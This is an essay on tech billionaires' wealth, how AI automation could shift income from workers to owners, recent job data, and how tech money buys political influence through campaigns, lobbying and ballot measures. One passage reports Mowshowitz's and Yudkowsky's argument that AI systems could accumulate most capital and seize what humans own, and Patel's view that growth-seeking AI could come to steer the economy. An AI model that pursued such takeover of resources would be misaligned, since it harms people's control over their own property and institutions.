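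Technology fortunes are especially hard to measure from reported income. Amazon and Tesla have never paid a dividend, so a founder who sells no shares may report almost no income from a stake worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Researchers therefore also need other information, such as realised capital gains or rich lists. Rich lists are less systematic than tax data, but they are probably more accurate for someone whose wealth is mainly in listed companies.

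Economists also disagree about how much the top 1%'s share of American income has grown. Thomas Piketty, Saez and Zucman found a large rise in that share since 1980. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States*, found a smaller rise before tax and little change since the 1960s after taxes and government benefits. Much of the difference comes from how the two teams allocate income that doesn't appear on tax returns. If people hide $100 billion from the tax authorities, allocating it in proportion to reported income assigns much of it to the top, while the results of random tax audits can support assigning more of it to people further down. The teams also treat retirement income and government spending differently.

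Auten and Splinter's result is compatible with the rich lists. Both teams try to divide up national income, which excludes most gains in share prices, even one as large as Musk's. People who say American inequality has barely risen since the 1960s and people who say it is at a record may both be right, because they may be using different statistics.

### Old fortunes or new ones

Most of today's billionaires did not inherit their wealth. According to Altrata, 62% are self-made, 30% combined an inheritance with money they made themselves, and 8% inherited everything, down from 11% in 2020. UBS counts more than two-thirds as self-made. We can't tell from these shares whether new fortunes are replacing old ones, because the number of billionaires is also growing.

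According to Fortune's (2025) summary of UBS's 2025 report, 109 Americans became billionaires in a year, 87 of them self-made, while only 18 billionaires died or fell below the threshold. The country ended the year with 924 billionaires, so the newcomers added 13% to the previous year's group, while about 2% of that group left. New fortunes were mostly adding to old ones rather than replacing them. However, the billion-dollar threshold is fixed, so rising share prices lift some people over it and keep others from falling below it.

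A list with a fixed number of places removes that effect. Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu compared the first Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans, from 1982, with the 2014 list and found only 34 names on both. Some of the others had died or divided their fortunes among their children, so the comparison overstates how many families lost their money. The economist Matthieu Gomez used the Forbes lists to divide the growth of top wealth shares since the 1980s into two main parts, the growth of fortunes already at the top and the arrival of new fortunes that overtook them. He attributes about half of the growth to newcomers. On this evidence, the last few decades fit a pattern of rising wealth concentration with turnover at the top better than one of entrenched fortunes.

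Turnover at the top of the technology industry has been much slower recently. Eight of the ten richest people in December 2026 made their fortunes in technology, all from companies founded no later than 2004. Several of them were already billionaires in the 1990s. So far, the largest gains from the AI boom have gone to people who got rich in earlier booms. If AI were replacing the old technology elite, we would expect founders of the newer AI laboratories to have taken some of the top ten places by now. They may still do so, since many of their companies were worth little until recently.

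Inheritance will also matter more. Altrata expects 1,673 billionaires to pass on $6.6 trillion by 2035, almost half of what all billionaires now own. It counts about 5,000 spouses and adult children among the main heirs, and they would receive an average of $1.3 billion each if all the money went to them. UBS found that the number of billionaires with multi-generational fortunes rose by 16% in its latest year, compared with 12% for the self-made. Shaban nevertheless expects 60% to 70% of billionaires to be self-made in ten years.

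### Where founders come from

A "self-made" fortune is one that wasn't inherited, but its owner may still have had a comfortable start. Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that the share of the Forbes 400 who had grown up wealthy fell from 60% in 1982 to 32% in 2011. People whose families had some money took almost all of those places, while the share who had grown up poor stayed at about 20%. The newer members were also more likely to have gone to college and to have made their money in technology or finance.

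Jeff Bezos's parents invested about $245,000 in Amazon in 1995, more than most families could have risked on an online bookshop. Jan Koum, a founder of WhatsApp, came to the United States from Ukraine as a teenager, and his family relied on food stamps. Both men count as self-made. Koum's case shows that a founder can start with very little, but we can't measure how much family money improves a founder's odds of success from individual cases.

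Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked American patent records to the tax returns of inventors' parents. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families in the poorer half. Differences in ability, as measured by maths scores at about age eight, explained less than a third of the gap. Growing up in a place with many inventors, or in a family that knew some, made children more likely to become inventors.

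Access to venture capital, the money that specialised funds invest in young companies, is also very uneven. Companies founded only by women receive around 2% of the venture capital invested in the United States each year. Some of this gap may reflect who starts the kind of company these funds look for, so it isn't a direct measure of bias. Whatever the cause, the chance to become one of the new rich depends on things people had before they started, as the amplification thesis predicts, and most of those who reach the top come from families that were already comfortable.

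### How much value founders keep

Defenders of the industry reply that founders keep very little of what they create. William Nordhaus's estimate of about 2%, which Andreessen relies on, comes from a 2004 paper on the American economy outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Nordhaus examined how far productivity gains had raised profits and how far they had lowered prices. He concluded that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and that this income shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy the idea. A simplified version of the calculation is:

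share kept = a × r ÷ (r + d)

Here a is the share of the value the innovator keeps at first, d is the rate at which that share shrinks, and r is the rate at which people discount future money. With a at 7%, d at 20% and r at 9%, the innovator keeps 2.2% of the total value.

The result depends heavily on d. Network effects and the difficulty of switching slow competitors, so a platform's advantage may shrink by much less than 20% a year. At 5% a year, the share the platform keeps doubles to 4.5%. If it also keeps 20% of the gain at first, it ends up with about 13%. Nordhaus's data end in 2001, before most of today's platforms existed, and average over every kind of productivity growth, including better methods that nobody could own. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much Google or Nvidia keeps, though it is a good reason to think that most of the benefit of new technology usually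 reaches people other than the innovator.

To try to measure the benefit of free services directly, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers offered people money to give up a service temporarily, and required some of them to do it. The median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. In larger surveys without real payments, the median amount people wanted for giving up a service for a year was about $17,500 for all search engines and about $8,400 for email. These amounts far exceed what the companies earn from each user, and national income statistics omit most of this value.

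Facebook still appears to keep a larger share of the value it creates than Nordhaus's average. The median user values the service at $48 a month, or $576 a year. In 2017, the company's revenue was about $84 per user in the United States and Canada, and roughly half of its revenue was profit. That profit is about 7% of the combined value to the user and the company, although the calculation ignores what advertisers gained and any harm to users.

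Social media could do considerable harm. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The participants became slightly happier and afterwards valued the service less. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave, themselves included. People may demand money to give up a service mainly because they don't want to be the only ones without it. This applies much less to search engines and maps, which are useful even to someone whose friends don't use them.

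The amplification thesis could be true even if users benefit greatly. A service worth $576 a year matters more to someone earning $10,000 than to someone earning $1 million, so free services may well narrow the gap in living standards. But users can't save that benefit, sell it, pass it on to their children or spend it on an election campaign, as owners can with the wealth they hold in shares.

Ordinary savers own part of these companies, mostly through pensions. In the Fed's 2022 survey, 58% of American families owned shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts. If the market rises by 10%, a family with $50,000 in an index fund gains $5,000, and a founder with $200 billion gains $20 billion. The ratio of their holdings stays the same, but both move further ahead of the 42% who own no shares. The richest tenth of households hold almost nine-tenths of the shares and mutual funds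 that Americans own outside their pensions.

The best news about inequality is that incomes across the whole world have become more equal. Milanovic estimates that the global Gini coefficient for income fell from about 0.70 around 2000 to about 0.60 in 2018, mainly because incomes in China, and later India, grew faster than those in rich countries. Most of the fall came from the growth of manufacturing and trade, so the technology companies' part in it is uncertain. By contrast, Americans received 94% of the 2026 increase in wealth in Bloomberg's index. China's growth can't keep lowering the global coefficient for much longer, because many Chinese people now earn more than the world average, and when their incomes rise, the gap between them and people in the poorest countries widens. Any further fall will depend mostly on growth in India and Africa.

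## What automation would do to the split between owners and workers

Technology founders are rich because they own shares, while most people live mainly on their wages. AI could therefore widen inequality by moving income from workers to owners, whatever the founders intend. Earlier machines took over a great deal of human work, but owners never ended up with most of the income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, puts the share of income going to capital in rich countries at between 20% and 40% historically. Trammell and Patel think full automation would break this pattern.

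### Why more machines have helped workers

Machines and workers have mostly made each other more productive. As the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) explains, a better desk helps someone get more done, and desks are more useful when there are people to use them. If a firm keeps buying desks without hiring anyone, each new desk brings a smaller return than the one before. Workers become scarce relative to desks, and employers bid up their wages.

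Someone who buys more equipment therefore raises their own income but slightly lowers other owners' returns. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Each owner can earn more by digging another, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their total earnings fall below where they started, and most of the benefit goes to the people who use the water.

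The strength of this effect depends on how readily firms replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms increase machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) gives an example in which wages rise by 10% relative to equipment costs and firms use 20% more equipment per worker, so σ is 2. Most estimates for real economies are well below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States.

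The standard formula for the capital share assumes that σ is the same however much capital there is. Economists call this constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

s = aK^((σ−1)/σ) ÷ [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]

Here s is the capital share, K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters in production. The formula also assumes that, under competition, each input earns what its last unit adds to output.

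Suppose the capital share is 35%, so owners receive 54 cents for every dollar that workers receive. Now give each worker ten times as much capital and keep everything else fixed. The formula multiplies the 54 cents by 10^((σ−1)/σ). If σ is 0.5, that means dividing by ten, which leaves owners with about 5 cents per dollar of wages. If σ is 1.5, it means multiplying by about 2.15, which gives them $1.16. The same model also shows what happens to the amounts people earn:

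| σ | New capital share | Change in owners' total income | Change in wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | −79% | +113% |
| 1 | 35% | +124% | +124% |
| 1.5 | 54% | +325% | +97% |

Wages roughly double in all three cases. When σ is 1.5, workers become much richer but owners gain far more, so a falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling pay.

In real economies, the capital share moves much less than this because productivity and saving change too. New technology has mostly made workers more productive. If ten times the capital arrives along with methods that let each worker do ten times as much, the balance between the two inputs stays the same, and so does the capital share. People would also stop buying machines long before the return on each one fell by 98%, as it does in the first row of the table.

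### Piketty's future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a major war interrupts it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so they own a growing share of capital. This can raise their share of all income without limit only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is above 1, and Piketty thought that it had been for centuries.

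Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. If capital were hard to substitute for labour, its scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Fortune (2015) reported an objection by Matthew Rognlie, then a graduate student at MIT, that Piketty had not accounted enough for depreciation, the value that capital loses as it ages. Trammell and Patel add that once Rognlie corrected for depreciation and changing prices and left out housing, the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions.

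They also use growth rates to argue against Piketty's history. If machines could already do without workers, investing in more machines could keep an economy growing by itself, and each improvement in the machines would permanently raise the growth rate. But the richest economies have grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty will probably be right once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. New robots will then no longer need workers to operate them, so adding robots won't lower their return and raise wages as more machines once did. They define "full automation" as having plentiful machines that can produce everything people value, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn very high wages, but nearly all income would go to owners.

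The Gini coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, each person's income would be proportional to their wealth, so the coefficient for income would also be 0.75. But about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and a small house does nothing to help produce chips or robots. Company shares would gain much more from automation, and Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for share ownership is well over 0.9. They therefore suggest that the coefficient for income could reach 0.95, though this is an illustration and not the result of a model. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

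Inequality could then keep growing, because some people would save more or earn higher returns. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows at 7% a year while the other grows at 5%, the first will be 2.6 times as large after fifty years. Founders of new companies now often overtake the old rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when AI systems start the companies, because an AI entrepreneur is itself capital that somebody owns. Inequality has widened recently even as new people reached the top. If Trammell and Patel are right, automation would entrench those already there.

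Trammell and Patel also worry that ordinary savers can't buy into the fastest-growing companies. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Their example was xAI, which the sultan of Oman could invest in but an American retirement saver could not. That example is out of date, because xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose shares trade publicly. Trammell later played down the concern in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long and guessed that it would keep getting easier for people to own a piece of the whole economy. But a late listing still leaves much of the gain with early investors. Someone who invests when a company is worth $10 billion makes 100 times their money if it lists at $1 trillion. A saver who buys at the listing could match that only if the company reached $100 trillion.

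Full automation would also remove the main way poor countries catch up with rich ones. Poor countries have plenty of workers who become much more productive when given modern equipment, which is why these countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for the past 75 years or so. The fall in global inequality since 2000 depended heavily on this kind of growth in China and India. If equipment no longer needs workers, a country's income will depend mostly on how much capital it already owns. Oil and minerals won't help most poor countries much, since natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

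### How far the owners' share could rise

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but he points out that it need not approach 100%. It could go from 30% to 70% and stop. It would reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour forever.

Capital will keep growing only if the return on each additional machine covers both the value machines lose each year and the reward savers want for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at about 3% to 5% a year. Machines might lose 5% of their value a year to physical wear, and AI hardware could lose another 20% to 30% to obsolescence because next year's chips will be better. If a machine loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, it must earn more than 33% a year. Albrecht stresses that the return must stay that high no matter how many machines already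 exist. The fast progress that lets machines replace workers therefore also makes machines a worse investment.

The CES formula supports him if technology stands still. When σ is above 1, the return on capital falls towards a floor equal to the starting return multiplied by s^(1/(σ−1)), where s is the starting capital share. Suppose machines earn 15% a year before depreciation and the capital share starts at 35%. If σ is 1.5, the floor is about 1.8%, which would not satisfy savers even if machines never wore out. If σ is 3, the floor is about 8.9%, which would satisfy savers if machines lose 5% of their value each year but not if they lose 30%. So machines that are fairly good at replacing workers would not necessarily take the capital share to 100%.

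Technology will keep improving, however. An advance that doubles what every machine produces also doubles the floor, so investment that had stopped could start again. Obsolescence is also a smaller obstacle than it looks. If the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% in a year, owners lose 30% on their old chips, but the same money now buys 43% more computing power. Some chips have also held their value well recently. Patel noted in the later conversation that Nvidia's H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although better chips were available. If its rent had fallen by 30% a year, it would have dropped by about two-thirds over that time. This may reflect a temporary shortage, but it shows that demand for AI can keep rents up for several years even as better chips appear.

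Even if Albrecht is right, inequality could reach record levels. If the same people rank highest in both wealth and wages, the Gini coefficient for income is the average of the coefficients for capital income and wages, weighted by their shares of income. With a capital share of 35% and a coefficient of 0.75 for capital income, the coefficient for wages must be 0.24 to produce today's income Gini of 0.42. If those two coefficients stay fixed, a capital share of 70% gives an income Gini of 0.60, and a share of 80% gives 0.65, slightly above South Africa's record. This is a rough guide, since many high earners own little and many retired people own a lot. But it suggests that people worried about inequality have reason to care about Albrecht's intermediate case nearly as much as the extreme one.

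The intermediate case also matters for policy, because people would still earn wages that governments could tax or subsidise. Albrecht thinks a tax on capital during this period would mostly hurt workers, because savers would build fewer machines as a result.

### Work that people want from other people

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that human work will lose its value. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810, compared with about 1% two centuries later. Machines replaced the farm workers, but people found new and better-paid kinds of work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined, and Thompson gives podcasting as an example.

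The history is encouraging, but we can't infer from it what happens when machines can do the new jobs too. Farm workers could move into factories and offices because tractors couldn't do the work there. Thompson's stronger argument is that people will want some things because a human made or did them. He expects AI-generated art to make human art more valuable, and thinks people will always prefer human partners, which leaves room for an economy of courtship and status.

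Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, has some experimental evidence for this. He told Patel about a study in which people bid real money for an art print. They bid much more for a unique print when they thought a person, rather than an AI, had made it. When they heard that there were 500 copies, they bid much less for the human print but about the same for the AI one. Imas thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist, and that many ordinary jobs offer a similar connection. For example, a patient may be happy for software to handle everything except explaining the diagnosis, which they want a doctor to do. But he says nobody has collected data on how much people will pay for this connection across the economy.

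The labour share could stay high if people want human work and quickly get enough of everything else. Trammell accepts that this could happen, because once automated goods become very cheap, people may spend less on them in total and more on work that only humans can do. But his central prediction is the opposite, which he explains with an imaginary economist in medieval Mongolia. That economist might have expected machines to satisfy everyone's demand for horses, yurts and yogurt, leaving people to spend all their extra money on singers. Instead, people invented countless other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

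Computing has so far fit the more hopeful view. Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold. Rents for H100 chips are rising, which suggests that AI may be reversing this decline by giving people new uses for computing. It is too early to tell whether the reversal will last.

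The spending of the very rich could affect the split more than the average person's tastes. Someone who soon has enough possessions will spend the rest on human company and services, or save less. Someone who wants to settle other planets can always use more robots, so they will keep saving and may eventually own most of the wealth. Patel argues that a few such people would be enough to produce this result, and gives Musk as a present-day example. A utopian project of this kind would raise the owners' share because it needs machines much more than human services. Imas replies that most rich people want wealth for the admiration it brings, and that earlier industrialists ended up building libraries. Patel answers that they did so partly because they were going to die, and he isn't sure that future industrialists will die.

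Income from human work could also be very unequal. A podcaster can reach millions of listeners, so a few popular ones may earn most of the money, much as superstar firms do. Nurses and teachers can't serve millions of people at once, so the income from their work would be spread among more people. Thompson is less troubled by inequality because he thinks everyone will have everything they need when AI can do everything. That depends on people without capital having some way to pay for what they need, or on somebody giving it to them.

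### Would today's owners keep what they own?

Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such capable AI while assuming that humans will still control it under the property laws of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes this his main objection. In *Dos Capital*, he accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several premises they left unstated. Trammell and Patel assume that humanity survives, that humans keep owning most of the capital and making sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects property claims however large they become.

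He sees a problem whether or not AI systems can own property. If they can't, they will find it hard to do business, and the property system may stop working. If they can, they will probably invest better than people do and end up with most of the capital. They might then take what humans still owned while continuing to respect each other's property, as powerful groups have often done to weaker ones. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

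Trammell and Patel say they set out to explore what follows from Piketty's model in an automated economy, without considering everything else that advanced AI might change. Patel has since moved towards Mowshowitz's position. In the later conversation, he suggested that competition would favour AI systems, or companies using them, that aim above all to grow, and that these might come to determine what the economy produces.

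Mowshowitz's objection weakens the prediction that the heirs of today's billionaires will own nearly everything, but it doesn't help workers, because wages would make up just as small a share of income if AI systems or a small ruling group took over the capital. The objection also applies mainly to the distant future. Courts and governments still enforce shareholders' claims, so a capital share that rose over the next ten years would benefit today's shareholders. Mowshowitz doesn't consider unequal wealth a problem in itself if everyone lives well, but he worries that wealth can become power. Workers might also lose political leverage once nobody needs their labour.

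### What has happened to jobs and wages so far

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this figure from a November report by two research and policy groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, to roughly 31.9 million, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

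The best evidence that AI is involved comes from entry-level jobs. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use a lot of AI, while it had hardly changed across the broader economy. AI can do many of the routine tasks that employers give to new staff, so we would expect beginners to suffer first. But industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, also hired unusually many people during the pandemic, and rising interest rates hit them hard. The Burning Glass Institute's *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* mentions both as possible causes, though its subtitle attributes the narrowing of "the first rung of office careers" to AI without that caveat. Moreover, RAISE US exists to help workers adapt to AI, with money from two dozen large companies and charities, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina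 Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, the estimate falls by more than a million. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, because the decline began in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few employers could have replaced office workers with AI. The later part of the decline is easier to attribute to AI, because the systems had become far more capable by then.

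Imas was more sceptical when he spoke to Patel in 2026. He cited an analysis by the Budget Lab at Yale and said that "you really have to squint" to see any effect of AI across the whole economy. The share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was higher than at any time except around 2000. Junior software developers were finding somewhat fewer jobs than the earlier trend predicted, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, increased. He also worried that companies might lay people off just to show they were keeping up with AI, even if this left them worse off.

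Good overall employment figures can hide a slow loss of good jobs. Imas described how American telephone companies took about twenty years, from 1920 to 1940, to replace their operators with automatic switching that already existed. The operators mostly found other work at lower pay. If AI affects office workers in the same way, their wages and careers will suffer long before the unemployment rate rises.

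The labour share is an even less sensitive measure. Suppose AI accounted for all 1.5 million missing jobs, each job would have paid $100,000, and owners kept all the money. Owners would then gain $150 billion a year, or about 0.6% of US national income. Ordinary fluctuations in the labour share could easily hide a change of that size.

The measured labour share in the United States has nevertheless fallen. Trammell and Patel cite data in which owners' share of income in nonfarm businesses reached 44%, though their share of income in the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Imas mentions research that found the labour share has not fallen if one uses the same accounting methods throughout. For example, American statisticians now count spending on software and research as investment, which adds to the measured income of capital.

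Even if the fall in labour's share of income is real, modern AI cannot have caused most of it, because it began decades earlier. Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that the share going to manufacturing workers had already dropped substantially by 2012, mainly because firms with low labour shares had grown. If AI is replacing workers, the labour share should now fall at firms that adopt it relative to similar firms that don't.

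## Turning technology money into political power

A rising capital share would also give owners more money to spend on politics. Technology owners already have at least five ways to turn money into political power. They can fund election campaigns, hire lobbyists, take government jobs or advise officials, buy media companies, and sell services that governments can't easily do without. Only campaign spending and lobbying leave a regular public record of the amounts, so those two get most of the attention.

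### Campaign money

An American may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, but a super PAC can accept any amount. It spends the money on its own advertising for or against candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, although the Federal Election Commission has allowed coordination on door-to-door canvassing since 2024. Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can stay anonymous by giving through a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors.

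One percent of donors gave 98% of the donations to outside groups, according to research by OpenSecrets cited in Cameron's *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (2026). Elon Musk gave the most, $486 million, nearly $200 million more than in 2024, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). The $486 million was about 0.055% of his fortune, equivalent to $55 for someone with $100,000. More than $200 million of it went into the Texas Senate race, as Mesa reports in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (2026). The Republican he supported there lost, and Democrats won both houses of Congress.

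### Lobbying and government jobs

Lobbyists try to persuade officials directly by suggesting wording for bills, supplying technical knowledge that small congressional offices lack, and warning legislators about effects on local jobs. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), POGO, a group that monitors the US government, links the increase to public criticism of AI and the prospect of regulation.

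The older companies' lobbying spending has been steadier. According to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, much as in previous years. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter. At that rate they would spend $80 million in a year, less than Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone spent on one campaign in California. Federal lobbying reports leave out lobbying of state governments and most public relations.

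Technology executives and investors who hold government roles can influence policy without a lobbyist. In early 2025, Musk led an effort to cut federal spending and staff, including at agencies that regulate his companies. David Sacks, a technology investor, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner in his investment firm. In March 2026, Trump appointed Brin, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison, Jensen Huang and Marc Andreessen to his council of advisers on science and technology.

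Advisers can sometimes get part of what Congress refuses. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. That December, Trump signed an order, promoted by his adviser Sacks, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal any of those laws, so the industry got much less than it would have from Congress.

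Companies can also give money to a president after the election. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes the millions that the AI industry gave for Trump's inauguration as an investment with clear "returns" in policy. The timing is consistent with that claim, but Trump might have favoured light regulation anyway, in which case the donors paid mainly for goodwill.

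### Media and essential services

A newspaper's owner can choose its editors and limit what they publish. In October 2024, Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris for president, and more than 250,000 people cancelled their subscriptions. An owner who depended on the paper's profits might have given in, but Bezos could afford the loss, and he later told the opinion section to defend personal liberties and free markets.

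The owner of a social network also controls how posts are ranked. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, which Musk had bought the year before, to see posts either in chronological order or as ranked by X's algorithm (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, 2026). People who switched to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but switching it off did not have the opposite effect. The experiment doesn't show that Musk intended this, since a system that promotes whatever keeps people reading could have the same effect.

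Selling to a government gives a company power when the government would need years to replace that company. In April 2025, the US Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 of 54 planned launches of military and intelligence satellites, worth $5.9 billion of the $13.7 billion total. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Having four suppliers reduces the Pentagon's dependence on any one of them, but moving data and software between clouds is slow and expensive. Suppliers can also restrict how customers use their services. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reports that the unit was using its cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

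A quarrel between Musk and Trump in June 2025 tested how much political power Musk gained from the government's reliance on SpaceX. After Musk attacked Trump's budget bill, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them too important to cancel. The government's dependence therefore protected SpaceX from retaliation, but it didn't let Musk decide policy, and Trump signed the bill a month later.

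### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of people with more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January. A healthcare workers' union proposed it to replace an estimated $100 billion in federal health funding that the state will lose over five years. About 90% of the revenue would have gone to healthcare, and the rest to education and food aid.

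The tax's wealthy opponents contributed $378.4 million, including money for two related measures, Propositions 41 and 42, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. Hong (2026), in *Silicon Valley’s richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*, reports that Brin gave about $102 million of the opponents' total. At Forbes's March valuation of his fortune, the tax would have cost him nearly $12 billion. If he expected to pay it, raising the chance of its defeat by one percentage point would have been enough to justify the gift financially. But he had started cutting ties with California and might have disputed the tax bill.

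The opponents also won protection against future taxes when voters passed Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on personal property such as financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires supplied most of the measure's $159 million in funding, while its advertisements presented it as a way to protect pensions and retirement accounts. The union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), but Proposition 42 is now an obstacle for the union and for Democrats who wanted a differently designed tax on assets.

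Money was one of several things working against Proposition 40. Governor Gavin Newsom, who says he favours a national tax on billionaires, argued that a state tax would drive rich people and their businesses away. San Francisco's Democratic committee voted 17 to 4 against it, though the state party supported it. Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association also opposed it, partly because California's budget relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that about half of voters in households earning under $100,000 supported the tax, while nearly six in ten of those earning more opposed it. So the result did not override a clear majority of lower-income voters.

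Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, offers another explanation, that Californians have long used ballot measures to reject or limit taxes. But LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) reports that the same voters approved a tax on high incomes, so a general dislike of taxes can't fully explain the result. Something about this tax or the campaign against it must also have mattered.

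The tax would have passed if about one in nineteen "no" voters had voted "yes". A spending advantage of more than ten to one could plausibly have persuaded that many people, but in earlier California campaigns the side with far more money has both won and lost. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent over $200 million, about ten times as much as their opponents, to keep their drivers from becoming employees, and won with 59% of the vote. In 2010, the energy company PG&E spent about $46 million on a measure to protect itself from public competitors, and lost to opponents who had almost no money.

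### Crypto and AI money in the midterms

Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections. They are separate groups with different aims, and the totals in White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, keep them apart:

| | Crypto groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $170.5 million | $79 million |
| House and Senate seats | 100 | 68 |
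| Spent to help Republicans | $125.5 million | $28.8 million |
| Spent to help Democrats | $45 million | $50.2 million |

The crypto industry developed the strategy in 2024. Its main network, Fairshake, raised a very large sum, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules, and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Its targets included Ohio senator Sherrod Brown, who lost his seat that year. When he ran again in 2026, crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, but he won.

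*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto groups' spending in competitive general elections and on outsiders included $69.5 million on bets that failed and $13.5 million on one that succeeded. Ohio accounted for all but about $5 million of the failed spending. The groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of their $48.5 million supported the winning side. They didn't spend everything they had, which *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) puts at roughly $260 million.

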